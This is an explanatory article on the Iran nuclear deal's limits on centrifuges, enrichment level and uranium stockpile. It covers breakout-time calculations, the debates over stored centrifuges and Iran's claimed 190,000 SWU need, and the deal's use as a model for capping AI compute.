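# Centrifuge, enrichment and stockpile limits in the Iran nuclear deal, and their use as a model for limits on AI compute

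## What the 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections to check them, and the other parties lifted economic sanctions. The deal limited the number and model of centrifuges Iran could run, how far it could enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could keep, where it could enrich and which new centrifuges it could test.

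US officials summarized the effect of the limits in one figure, the breakout time. This is the time between deciding to break the limits and having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time needed to build the bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress (December 2019), gives a breakout time of two to three months for October 2013 and, citing US officials, one year under the deal. Both figures are based on a calculation about enrichment.

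### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Enrichment raises the percentage of uranium-235, which is called the enrichment level. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the best level for today's ordinary power reactors at around 5 percent and the level that bomb designers prefer above 90 percent. A bomb becomes theoretically possible at about 20 percent, but at that level it would need an impractically large mass of uranium.

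The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight. Operators first convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which they can feed into centrifuges as a gas. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Gas flows through continuously and leaves in two streams, one slightly enriched and the other slightly depleted.

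A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the depleted one. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together in a cascade, where each stage further enriches the output of the one before. Adding stages in series raises the enrichment level, and adding machines in parallel raises the flow. The first complete cascade that Iran tested, in April 2006, had 164 machines. The depleted uranium left over is called the tails, and the operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in it, usually 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Leaving less saves natural uranium but takes more enrichment work.

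The unit of that effort is the separative work unit (SWU). It measures how much sorting has taken place, not energy or the weight of the product. It is calculated from the quantities and enrichment levels of the uranium that went in and came out, so it is the same whatever machine did the sorting. Centrifuges are rated in SWU per year. Holdren puts a modern Western machine at about 50, Iran's oldest model at 0.8 to 1 and its newest at 6 to 10. The oldest is the IR-1, and the deal limits the number of these machines, not their output in SWU. Iran's advanced centrifuges are the later IR-2m, IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, each with a design output several times that of an IR-1.

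Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 5 percent uranium-235, the level used in reactor fuel. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent it has 19, so most of the unwanted uranium-238 is already gone. Holdren calculates that, with tails of 0.3 percent, producing a kilogram of uranium at 93 percent takes 202 separative work units from natural uranium but only 58 from uranium at 5 percent. Starting from reactor fuel therefore saves 71 percent of the work.

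A plant that makes low-enriched uranium can use the same machines to enrich it to weapon levels. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and an operator can flush it in less than an hour. Even with first-generation machines, the gas needs to pass through only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon levels. Wood and colleagues conclude that an operator could feed a cascade's low-enriched product back into the same cascade and begin making highly enriched uranium within days. Repiping the machines into a longer cascade takes more time at the start but is more efficient afterwards.

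A large power reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, by Holdren's figures. One bomb's worth of uranium, taken as 25 kg enriched to 90 percent, needs about 195 SWU per kilogram with the same feed and tails, or about 4,900 SWU in all. A plant just large enough to fuel one reactor could therefore produce material for about thirty bombs a year instead. A capacity limit high enough to allow a national fuel industry gives very little protection against a bomb, so the parties had to argue over how far below that level Iran's programme should be.

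The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, relies on detecting misuse early enough for governments to react. A breakout of a few weeks leaves them hardly any time. Breakout time also doesn't account for covert production of material at undeclared sites. Such sites are hard to find, because a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service building and leaks so little gas that the gas can't be detected more than a few kilometres away. The Congressional Research Service judged that Iran would probably use hidden facilities if it pursued a bomb, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a diversion at the known ones.

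### The bargain

Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when an exile group exposed its site at Natanz in August 2002. In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and then imposed sanctions. Iran kept installing centrifuges. It had nearly 20,000 IR-1 centrifuges before the deal, according to Rauf's chapter *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

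The first agreement to halt this growth was the Joint Plan of Action, a renewable six-month interim accord reached on 24 November 2013. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, to keep half of its 20 percent uranium as oxide for making reactor fuel, and to dilute the rest to no more than 5 percent. Iran also agreed to install no more centrifuges and to build them only to replace damaged ones. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and to Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant. In return, the other side paused its efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further and released some of Iran's oil revenue held abroad. It also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, though both sides kept most of their bargaining leverage.

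The accord also fixed the outline of the final deal. Iran would keep an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", with agreed limits on enrichment level, capacity, location and stocks for a period still to be settled. These limits replaced the Security Council's demand for a full suspension. Iran, which had claimed the right to an unrestricted programme, would have to wait before being treated like any other state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The remaining negotiations were largely about numbers and dates. The parties had hoped to finish the final deal and begin carrying it out within a year, but they needed almost twenty months just to agree on the text.

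Iran received sanctions relief under the deal, whose full text the United States Institute of Peace published as *The Final Deal* (2015). The Security Council would terminate seven resolutions against Iran. The EU would end its nuclear-related economic sanctions, including those on oil and gas purchases, banking, insurance, shipping and access to the SWIFT payment-messaging system. The United States would stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions on Iranian banks, oil and several industries, and would permit sales of passenger aircraft. American sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles stayed in place, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

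The deal took effect on 18 October 2015, Adoption Day, but Iran received the main sanctions relief only on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had verified its opening steps. By then Iran had taken out more than 13,000 centrifuges, disposed of 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak. From then on, a Joint Commission of eight members (Iran, the six powers and the EU) interpreted the limits and approved exceptions. The IAEA estimated that its extra work in Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, and Rauf reports that voluntary contributions were to cover the full amount in 2016.

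The deal set out a procedure for restoring sanctions if Iran breached its commitments. A party that complained of serious non-performance and was not satisfied with the response could notify the Security Council, which would then vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief. If the Council did not vote to continue it within 30 days, the old sanctions returned, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Iran stated in the same text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments.

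### The limits and their durations

The table lists the main limits in Annex I of the deal. Each limit's duration runs from Implementation Day, and the last column gives the resulting end date. Two entries concern plutonium, which can be used in a bomb instead of enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state must reprocess the used fuel to separate it.

| Subject | Limit | Duration | Planned end |
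|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s in at most 30 cascades, at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Research on centrifuges | Tests with uranium only on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium | Mainly 8 to 10 years | January 2024 to January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years | January 2031 |
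| Fordow | No enrichment, no enrichment research and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Arak and other heavy-water reactors | Arak rebuilt so as not to make weapon-grade plutonium; no further heavy-water reactors | 15 years for the ban on further reactors; used fuel leaves Iran for Arak's lifetime | January 2031 for the ban |
| Reprocessing | None, apart from the production of medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years | January 2031 |
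| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | IAEA inventory and surveillance | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all production and purchases | 25 years | January 2041 |

Summaries of the deal are often imprecise about the centrifuge limit. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a ceiling of 6,104 centrifuges in operation, which combines 5,060 at Natanz with 1,044 at Fordow. But the deal barred the Fordow machines from enriching uranium. Two of the six cascades there were to make stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses, and the other four were to stand idle. The fact sheet also gives the stockpile limit in one place as 300 kg of uranium, when the limit was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6). Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight of UF6, so 300 kg of the compound holds only 202.8 kg of uranium. A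 limit of 300 kg of uranium would have let Iran keep nearly 50% more.

The limits were due to end in stages. Iran could have begun to expand its enrichment capacity in 2026, but the caps on its enrichment level and uranium stockpile would have stayed in place for five more years. Inspectors were to keep monitoring centrifuge rotors and uranium ore after every cap on enrichment had ended. This would have made a secret enrichment plant harder to build, because Iran would have had to obtain both centrifuges and uranium outside the supply that inspectors were counting. Sanctions relief followed a different schedule, with its later milestones counted from Adoption Day, so the Security Council resolution behind the deal was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, three months before the cap on centrifuges.

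None of these limits operates today. The United States left the deal in May 2018. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*. Iran disputes their return, and in October 2025 it declared all the restrictions terminated (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Iran still refuses the IAEA access to bombed nuclear sites and that the US president says he needs no new agreement.

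People who want to cap AI compute, the computing capacity available for building AI systems, are still interested in the deal because it is a detailed example of rival governments setting numerical limits on a technology with both ordinary and dangerous uses. The counterpart of the centrifuge is the AI chip, a processor that carries out very many arithmetic operations in parallel. A cluster is a set of these chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A training run is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, much as a batch of enriched uranium represents a total amount of separative work and a centrifuge does a certain amount per year. Inspectors can count chips, as they can count centrifuges, and the same cluster can train a harmless model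 or a dangerous one. In the preamble to the JCPOA, the parties denied that its provisions set a precedent for any other state, so people drafting AI limits can only borrow its methods without treating it as a precedent.

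## Setting the target: calculating a one-year breakout time

The Obama administration set a goal of one year for Iran's breakout time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*, and US negotiators looked for limits that would reach it. Because the goal was a length of time, they could trade one limit against another. Breakout time depends on how fast Iran can enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it starts with, so Iran could keep more centrifuges if it accepted a smaller stockpile. Negotiators could also compare the breakout time with the time other governments would need to stop a breakout, which the limits were meant to provide.

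### Why the target was a year

The framework that the parties reached in Lausanne in April 2015 would keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, according to the White House's summary, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. President Obama told NPR (2015) that US intelligence estimated the pre-deal breakout time at two to three months, and that under the deal the United States would have more than a year to respond if Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb. The US energy secretary, Moniz (2015), gave the same two figures in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* and said the aim was to have enough time to respond if Iran's programme proved not to be peaceful.

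Heinonen and Henderson's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* says Washington believed a full year would be enough to detect a violation and then take diplomatic or military action. Neither Obama nor Moniz said in these statements how much of the year each of these steps would need.

In *The Iran Time Bomb*, the critics Hayden (a former CIA director), Heinonen (a former head of inspections at the IAEA) and Takeyh concluded that a year might be too short to respond to a suspected violation. US intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories would first have to check the evidence, and the IAEA would then negotiate with Iran over access to the suspected site. Each step could take months. The Security Council would need at least a few more months to argue over the findings and agree on sanctions, which would then take time to hurt Iran's economy. Hayden and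 colleagues accepted that the United States could use force without waiting for any of this, but noted that it had never done so over a violation of an arms-control agreement. They also expected Iran to cheat in small steps that would not provoke a crisis.

Their schedule fits an ambiguous violation better than the open dash that breakout time measures. If Iran expelled the inspectors or took centrifuges out of sealed storage, governments wouldn't need months to establish that something was wrong. The final deal also shortened the Security Council's part, because sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That would leave most of the year for pressure or force. In *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021), Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, judged that a year had given diplomacy an adequate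 chance, but that it was much less likely to succeed in the roughly three months that remained by 2021.

The one-year target was therefore a judgment about how quickly governments can act. Three equations are largely enough to calculate whether a particular set of limits meets it.

### The baseline calculation

An enrichment plant divides its feed into two streams, the enriched product and the depleted tails. The mass of the feed (F) equals the mass of the product (P) plus the mass of the tails (T), and the same balance holds for the uranium-235 alone. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, then:

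F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Combining the two gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

The third equation gives the separative work. It uses a value function, V(x), which assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium according to its enrichment level:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either one. The work is the total value of the two streams that come out minus the value of the feed that went in:

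SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

*Coming Up Short*, an online post of simplified breakout calculations, applies these equations to a two-step route. Iran first enriches natural uranium to the deal's limit of 3.67 percent and then enriches that material to 90 percent. For the first step, with natural uranium at 0.711 percent and tails of 0.3 percent, one kilogram of product takes 8.1995 kg of feed and leaves 7.1995 kg of tails. The work is:

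3.0277 + (7.1995 × 5.7713) − (8.1995 × 4.8689) = 4.66 SWU

The same equations give the figures for the second step.

| Step | Feed | Product | Tails | Feed per kg of product | Work per kg of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.711% | 3.67% | 0.3% | 8.20 kg | 4.66 SWU |
| Second | 3.67% | 90% | 1.5% | 40.78 kg | 39.76 SWU |

One bomb's worth of uranium, 25 kg at 90 percent, takes about 1,020 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent. The permitted stock supplies 203 kg. Iran would have to make the other 817 kg from about 6.7 tonnes of natural uranium, which takes about 3,800 SWU. Enriching the 1,020 kg to 90 percent takes another 994 SWU, for a total of about 4,800. If each of the 5,060 permitted IR-1s does 1 SWU a year, they would need 11.4 months, not counting time spent rearranging the machines.

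The same method explains why the breakout time was so short before the deal. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts about 9,900 IR-1s enriching uranium and 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as UF6. Iran already had far more than the 1,020 kg it needed for the second step, so it could have skipped the first. Those centrifuges could have done the remaining 994 SWU in about five weeks. The official estimate of two to three months is longer, but plausible once time for setting up the cascades is added.

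### How the assumptions change the answer

Breakout estimates often circulate without their assumptions, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out. The White House parameters and Moniz's testimony both give the one-year result without the calculation. The table below changes one part of the baseline at a time. The reinstallation rows assume that Iran installs two cascades a month, each with about 170 machines, and that each starts operating the month after installation. The IR-2m rows assume that Iran first installs 1,000 IR-2ms, each with a capacity of 4 SWU a year, and then stored IR-1s.

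| Assumption | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.4 |
| Bomb needs 27.8 kg at 90 percent | 12.9 |
| Bomb needs 13 kg at 90 percent | 4.8 |
| Tails of 0.4 percent in the first step | 9.9 |
| Tails of 0.71 percent in the second step | 9.2 |
| Each IR-1 produces 0.9 SWU a year | 12.6 |
| All machines stop for one month for repiping | 12.4 |
| Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s | 9.0 |
| Iran reinstalls stored IR-2ms first | 7.0 |
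| Iran reinstalls stored IR-2ms first, starting six months late | 9.9 |

The estimated breakout time depends most on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need, and even the official convention has two versions. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. At the slightly higher enrichment that Heinonen uses in a fact sheet on breakout, it is about 27 kg. Many accounts of the deal instead count 25 kg of total enriched uranium. Using the IAEA's definition adds a month and a half, which moves the result from just under a year to just over one.

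A smaller bomb shortens the breakout time more than proportionally. Cutting the uranium needed from 25 kg to 13 kg, a 48 percent reduction, shortens the breakout time by 57 percent. The existing stock is the same size in both cases, so it covers a larger share of what the smaller bomb needs.

Iran could also save time by wasting uranium. If it left 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the first-step tails instead of 0.3, it would use 10.5 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product instead of 8.2, but would finish six weeks sooner. In the second step, the baseline assumes that Iran discards tails of 1.5 percent, which are twice as rich as natural uranium, so a good deal of enrichment work is lost with them. Reducing the tails to the natural level would save about two months of enrichment, but it would require cascades with more stages, and building them would take up some of the time saved.

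The output of the machines was uncertain too. Heinonen and Henderson warned that nobody outside Iran knew the IR-1's exact output, so US estimates of it might be too low. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, used 0.9 to 1 SWU a year per machine. At that rate, the baseline would slightly understate the time available.

Set-up time, by contrast, lengthens breakout, especially if Iran stops its cascades to repipe them. *Coming Up Short* estimates nine months of processing under the deal's limits, with new IR-1 cascades added at two a month, and says reconfiguration would bring the total closer to a year. But it assumes a starting stock of 300 kg of uranium, while the deal's limit is 300 kg of UF6, which contains 203 kg of uranium. Using the lower figure would add almost another month.

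With the starting stock fixed, breakout time is inversely proportional to enrichment capacity. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* started from the official 12 months and calculated that a breakout in four weeks would take 13 times as many IR-1s, or about 65,000. Someone drafting a cap can use the same relationship: a six-month target would have allowed Iran twice the capacity. But breakout time depends on the capacity operating during the breakout, which could have exceeded the cap because Iran had thousands more centrifuges in storage.

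### The dispute over stored centrifuges

The deal required Iran to remove its surplus centrifuges and keep them under IAEA monitoring, but didn't require Iran to destroy them. About 1,000 were IR-2ms, each able to do roughly the work of four IR-1s.

David Albright, the president of the Institute for Science and International Security, agreed with the administration's breakout estimate for the centrifuges left running. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015), he estimated that with about 6,000 IR-1s, 300 kg of low-enriched UF6 and no 20 percent material available, Iran would have an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12. If Iran also reinstalled stored centrifuges at a rate of two cascades a month, beginning with the IR-2ms, he estimated that the time would fall to six or seven months, or to nine or ten if it reinstalled only IR-1s. The Institute's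 2016 report gave seven months for the IR-2m case and said Iran would likely redeploy those machines in a breakout.

The baseline calculation supports these figures, giving 7.0 months with the IR-2ms and 9.0 without them. The result doesn't depend much on the exact performance of the IR-2m. Albright put its output at 3 to 5 SWU a year, which gives 7.5 to 6.6 months. Some experts thought Iran might have made as many as 3,000 IR-2ms. Even if Iran had kept installing them after the first thousand, producing the material for one bomb would still have taken about six and a half months.

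According to Albright, Moniz answered that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall all its dismantled equipment. But Albright calculated that this would mean reinstalling an average of two to more than three cascades a month, which is at least as fast as he had assumed. Iran would need only the first six of those cascades to bring back its IR-2ms, and it could have them working in about three months.

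The official figure is easier to defend if Iran would have had trouble restarting the machines. Iran had never operated IR-2m cascades in the main plant at Natanz, although it had run one in the pilot plant there for several years. The deal required Iran to remove pipework and other cascade equipment, but apparently not everything used to feed in and withdraw gas. If these obstacles delayed the start of reinstallation by six months, the breakout time would return to almost ten months. Albright wanted Iran to dismantle the IR-2ms in a way that made redeployment harder, but he had warned in *Testimony of David Albright before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2014) that build-back times of six to twelve months could be difficult to achieve in practice.

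Twelve months is a reasonable estimate for the centrifuges that the deal left in operation. For all the centrifuges Iran could have brought into use, seven months is the better planning figure unless inspectors and engineers could show that reinstallation would start late. Given the uncertainties, Albright did not consider a fall to nine or ten months very significant, but he thought a fall to six or seven was significant because it contradicted the claim of a year.

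A much lower estimate came from Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, written in July 2015, shortly before the final deal, Kuperman accepted that the official assumptions gave about a year. He then changed three of them:

- He cut the uranium needed for a bomb from 27 kg to 13 kg, citing a Natural Resources Defense Council study of what a bomb-maker with low technical capability would need. This halved the time to six months.
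- He assumed that Iran would convert a sixth of its 20 percent uranium from solid form back into gas, which cut the time by a third, to four months.
- He assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2ms during the first two months, which removed one more month.

The outside analysts Graham Allison and Gary Samore had already disputed the same three assumptions in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, a reply to an earlier newspaper article by Kuperman. They argued that a first bomb would probably take more uranium than the minimum an expert would need, and that the deal would remove the uranium enriched to 20 percent. They accepted that Iran could reassemble its stored centrifuges in weeks or months, but said inspectors would detect this immediately.

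The final text largely settled the point about 20 percent uranium by requiring Iran to make the material into reactor fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad. The point about detection doesn't answer Kuperman, because he was describing an open breakout, in which the centrifuges keep running after inspectors raise the alarm. Without the 20 percent uranium but with his other two assumptions, the baseline calculation gives 3.6 months, close to his own result. The drop from 7.0 months comes entirely from the smaller bomb.

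Kuperman's conclusion that the deal would bring very little improvement is weaker. He compared his three months, which assumed 13 kg per bomb, with the official pre-deal figure, which assumed the larger bomb. Changing the definition of a bomb changes both figures, so a comparison has to use the same definition for both. Before the deal, Iran's operating centrifuges would have needed less than three weeks to produce 13 kg, so the deal would still have lengthened the breakout time several times over.

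### What breakout time leaves out

The calculation leaves out production at hidden sites. US intelligence agencies and the Congressional Research Service both considered this the more likely route to a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Governments might not know that a breakout had begun at a hidden plant. In his testimony, Moniz dealt with this route separately, relying on inspectors' access to suspicious sites and their monitoring of the supply of uranium and centrifuges.

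Breakout time also ends before Iran has a weapon. Iran would still have to convert the uranium into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile or other means of delivery. The Arms Control Association expected this to take several months or longer. Moniz argued that the deal's bans on uranium metallurgy and certain explosives work added to the breakout time. But the extra months are hard to rely on, because Iran could prepare many of the parts in advance and hide this work more easily than enrichment. Levite reports that the ban on weapons work was never implemented through inspections, and estimates that monitoring it could provide more than a year of warning.

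Another objection is that Iran would gain little from a single bomb's worth of uranium. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) described breakout time as a convenient shorthand but not a meaningful threshold in a real attempt. The Arms Control Association similarly thought Iran highly unlikely to abandon the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested weapon. According to Levite, Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 recorded a plan for five weapons. Under the baseline calculation, Iran would need 25 months to produce enough material for two bombs using only the permitted centrifuges, and five and a half years for five. If it reinstalled its stored machines, it would have enough for two in about 13 months, so the dispute over storage matters even more for a small arsenal than for a first bomb.

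Kuperman gave a reason to measure breakout time to the first bomb, even if Iran planned to build several. Iran could announce that it had a weapon and threaten to use it against anyone who attacked its nuclear sites, while it enriched uranium for more. It might be bluffing, but other governments couldn't be sure. This is a good argument for requiring a response to work before Iran has enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

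Breakout time measures Iran's technical capacity, not whether it wants a bomb. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, which defended the deal in 2015, accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether an open dash for a bomb was a realistic enough risk to base policy on. Breakout time was still useful for setting the caps, because limits on declared centrifuges and uranium can only slow production at declared sites, and breakout time shows by how much. It is a poor measure of the whole deal, since Iran could have stayed a year from a bomb's worth of uranium at Natanz while making the same material at an undeclared site.

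## Agreeing how much enrichment capacity Iran needed

US negotiators derived their ceiling on enrichment from breakout time. Iranian negotiators started from the fuel Iran's reactors would use, and the phrase "practical needs" in the 2013 interim accord gave them grounds to do so. The phrase appears again in the preface to the final agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), but neither document defines it. The parties left open which reactors counted, by what date, and whether a country needs to enrich uranium for fuel it can buy.

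### The claim of 190,000 SWU

Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, gave a figure for Iran's needs in a speech to government officials on 7 July 2014, two weeks before the negotiators' self-imposed deadline. According to the translation in Al-Monitor's *Chief of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization clarifies nuclear needs* (2014), he said the other side wanted Iran to accept a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year, up from its earlier positions of 500 and then 1,000. He then said, "Our officials say that we need 190,000 SWU." He added that Iran might not need this much for two or even five years, but that this was the country's final need.

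The 10,000 SWU that Khamenei attributed to the other side was about the capacity of the centrifuges Iran was already operating. In *When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians*, François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, put the Western goal lower, at 4,000 to 6,000 SWU. The Reuters report *Iran's Supreme Leader calls for more enrichment capacity*, by Moghtader and Dahl, gave Khamenei's larger figure, 190,000 SWU, as 190,000 centrifuges. The two are equivalent only if every machine is an IR-1.

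Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the next day that the Bushehr power reactor needed 190,000 SWU a year, according to ISNA's *Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel* (2014). In the version in *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014), from the United States Institute of Peace's The Iran Primer, he also included the Tehran research reactor and the unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran would need the capacity in about eight years, when its fuel contract with Russia ran out.

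A week later, an Iranian website close to the government published the calculation. It came to 190,738 SWU a year for Bushehr alone, excluding a further 10 percent for waste, according to the summary in The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*.

### What the reactors would use

Outside experts estimated about half as much. Glaser, Mian and colleagues calculated in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (2014) that Bushehr, a 915-megawatt reactor, uses 27 tonnes of uranium a year, and that enriching it to 3.5 percent takes about 100,000 SWU. Salehi's own figures give a similar estimate. He said on television that Bushehr needed 30 tonnes a year and that Iran was enriching 2.5 tonnes (Tasnim, *Iran Needs 30 Tons of Enriched Uranium A Year*). Glaser and colleagues put the output of Iran's operating centrifuges at 7,000 to 10,000 SWU a year. Bushehr would need twelve times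 that, or 84,000 to 120,000 SWU, if its fuel were enriched to the same level as the 2.5 tonnes and the tails contained the same proportion of uranium-235.

But those two assumptions matter a great deal. The equations for breakout time also give the enrichment work needed to make reactor fuel, and the table shows the results for Bushehr.

| Fuel per year | Enrichment level | Tails | SWU per year |
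|---|---|---|---|
| 27 tonnes | 3.5% | 0.4% | 98,000 |
| 27 tonnes | 3.5% | 0.3% | 117,000 |
| 30 tonnes | 3.5% | 0.3% | 130,000 |
| 30 tonnes | 3.5% | 0.2% | 162,000 |
| 30 tonnes | 4.5% | 0.3% | 187,000 |

Iran could therefore get close to 190,000 SWU without an arithmetical error, by assuming slightly more fuel at a higher enrichment level. It also had little natural uranium, which gave it a reason to prefer low tails. Still, 190,000 is at the top of the range for Bushehr. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) judged it clearly too high for that reactor and much too low for the five to twenty reactors that Iranian officials talked of building. It suggested that Khamenei may have chosen the figure expecting it to be bargained down.

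The research reactors needed very little by comparison. The Tehran reactor needed 830 SWU a year by the Iranian calculation, and Iran had already stockpiled enough uranium to run it for at least a decade. Glaser and colleagues estimated that Arak would need 750 to 3,000 SWU a year, depending on its power, if Iran converted it to enriched fuel. If Arak needed 1,500, the two reactors together would need about 2,300 SWU a year. Iran had also talked of building four or five more research reactors, which would each need about 1,500 SWU a year at 10 megawatts, but the first was still being designed.

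Almost the whole claim therefore depended on Bushehr. In February 2005 Russia had agreed to supply the reactor's fuel for ten years and take back the used fuel, as described in Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*. The reactor started up late, so the contract was due to end in 2021 or 2022. Until then Iran had no use for a large enrichment plant, a point conceded in the Iranian calculation itself.

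### Iran's case for making its own fuel

Iran's main argument was that foreign suppliers had been unreliable. It owned 10 percent of Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium, but was denied its share of the output. In the late 1980s, Iran bought 116 kg of uranium from Argentina to fuel the Tehran reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security found that no other country was willing to sell it more until an offer in October 2009. That offer did not lead to a sale, and Iran made the fuel itself.

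Russia was not an obviously safer supplier. When it signed the 2005 fuel contract, a senior US official told reporters that Moscow would not finish the reactor until Iran had met its international obligations, and a State Department official suggested that Russia might use the fuel as leverage. An Iranian planner could reasonably conclude that the fuel would stop in a political crisis. The Iranian calculation, citing an estimate by the American physicist Frank von Hippel, put the cost of a supply cut at $4 billion a year if twenty reactors stood idle.

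Iran also appealed to its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and sets no ceiling on centrifuges. Its negotiators objected that scrapping installed machines went beyond what the treaty required. Pride and past losses mattered too. Glaser and colleagues reported that Iranian policymakers believed they had sacrificed a great deal for enrichment, including assassinated scientists and sanctions losses that one estimate put above $100 billion. The Iranian website warned against reducing the programme to something "symbolic and meaningless" and called for industrial-scale enrichment as a technological goal even if Iran went on importing fuel. A need of that kind can't be confirmed or refuted by calculating reactor demand.

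### The reply that Iran could import

Western officials answered that Iran did not need to enrich at home, since Russia and others could sell it better fuel for less, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News. Supply also did not have to end with the contract. Russia took on the reactor under a 1992 agreement, and Article 5 commits Russian organizations to supply fuel for the plant's entire lifespan, as Kimball and Davenport noted in *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*.

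In November 2014 Russia went further and agreed to build eight more reactors in Iran and fuel them "throughout the entire lifecycle" (World Nuclear News, *Russia to build eight more reactors in Iran*). This greatly weakened the argument that new reactors would require new centrifuges. Nicoullaud had warned that if Russia instead offered to share the production of Bushehr's fuel with Iran, Western governments would find it extremely difficult to hold Iran to a few thousand centrifuges.

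Self-reliance was also harder than Iran's argument suggested, because enrichment is only one step in making fuel. Heinonen, writing for the Belfer Center in September 2014, used Iran's own data to show that Bushehr needed 160 tonnes of natural uranium a year while Iran's mills produced about 70. Iran's known recoverable deposits at the two sites, about 1,000 tonnes, would have run the reactor for roughly six years. Heinonen argued that a country unable to buy enrichment would probably have trouble buying uranium too. Iran would also have needed Russia's cooperation to make fuel assemblies that fitted the reactor, and Nicoullaud noted that Russia could withdraw its safety guarantee if Iran loaded its own assemblies without permission.

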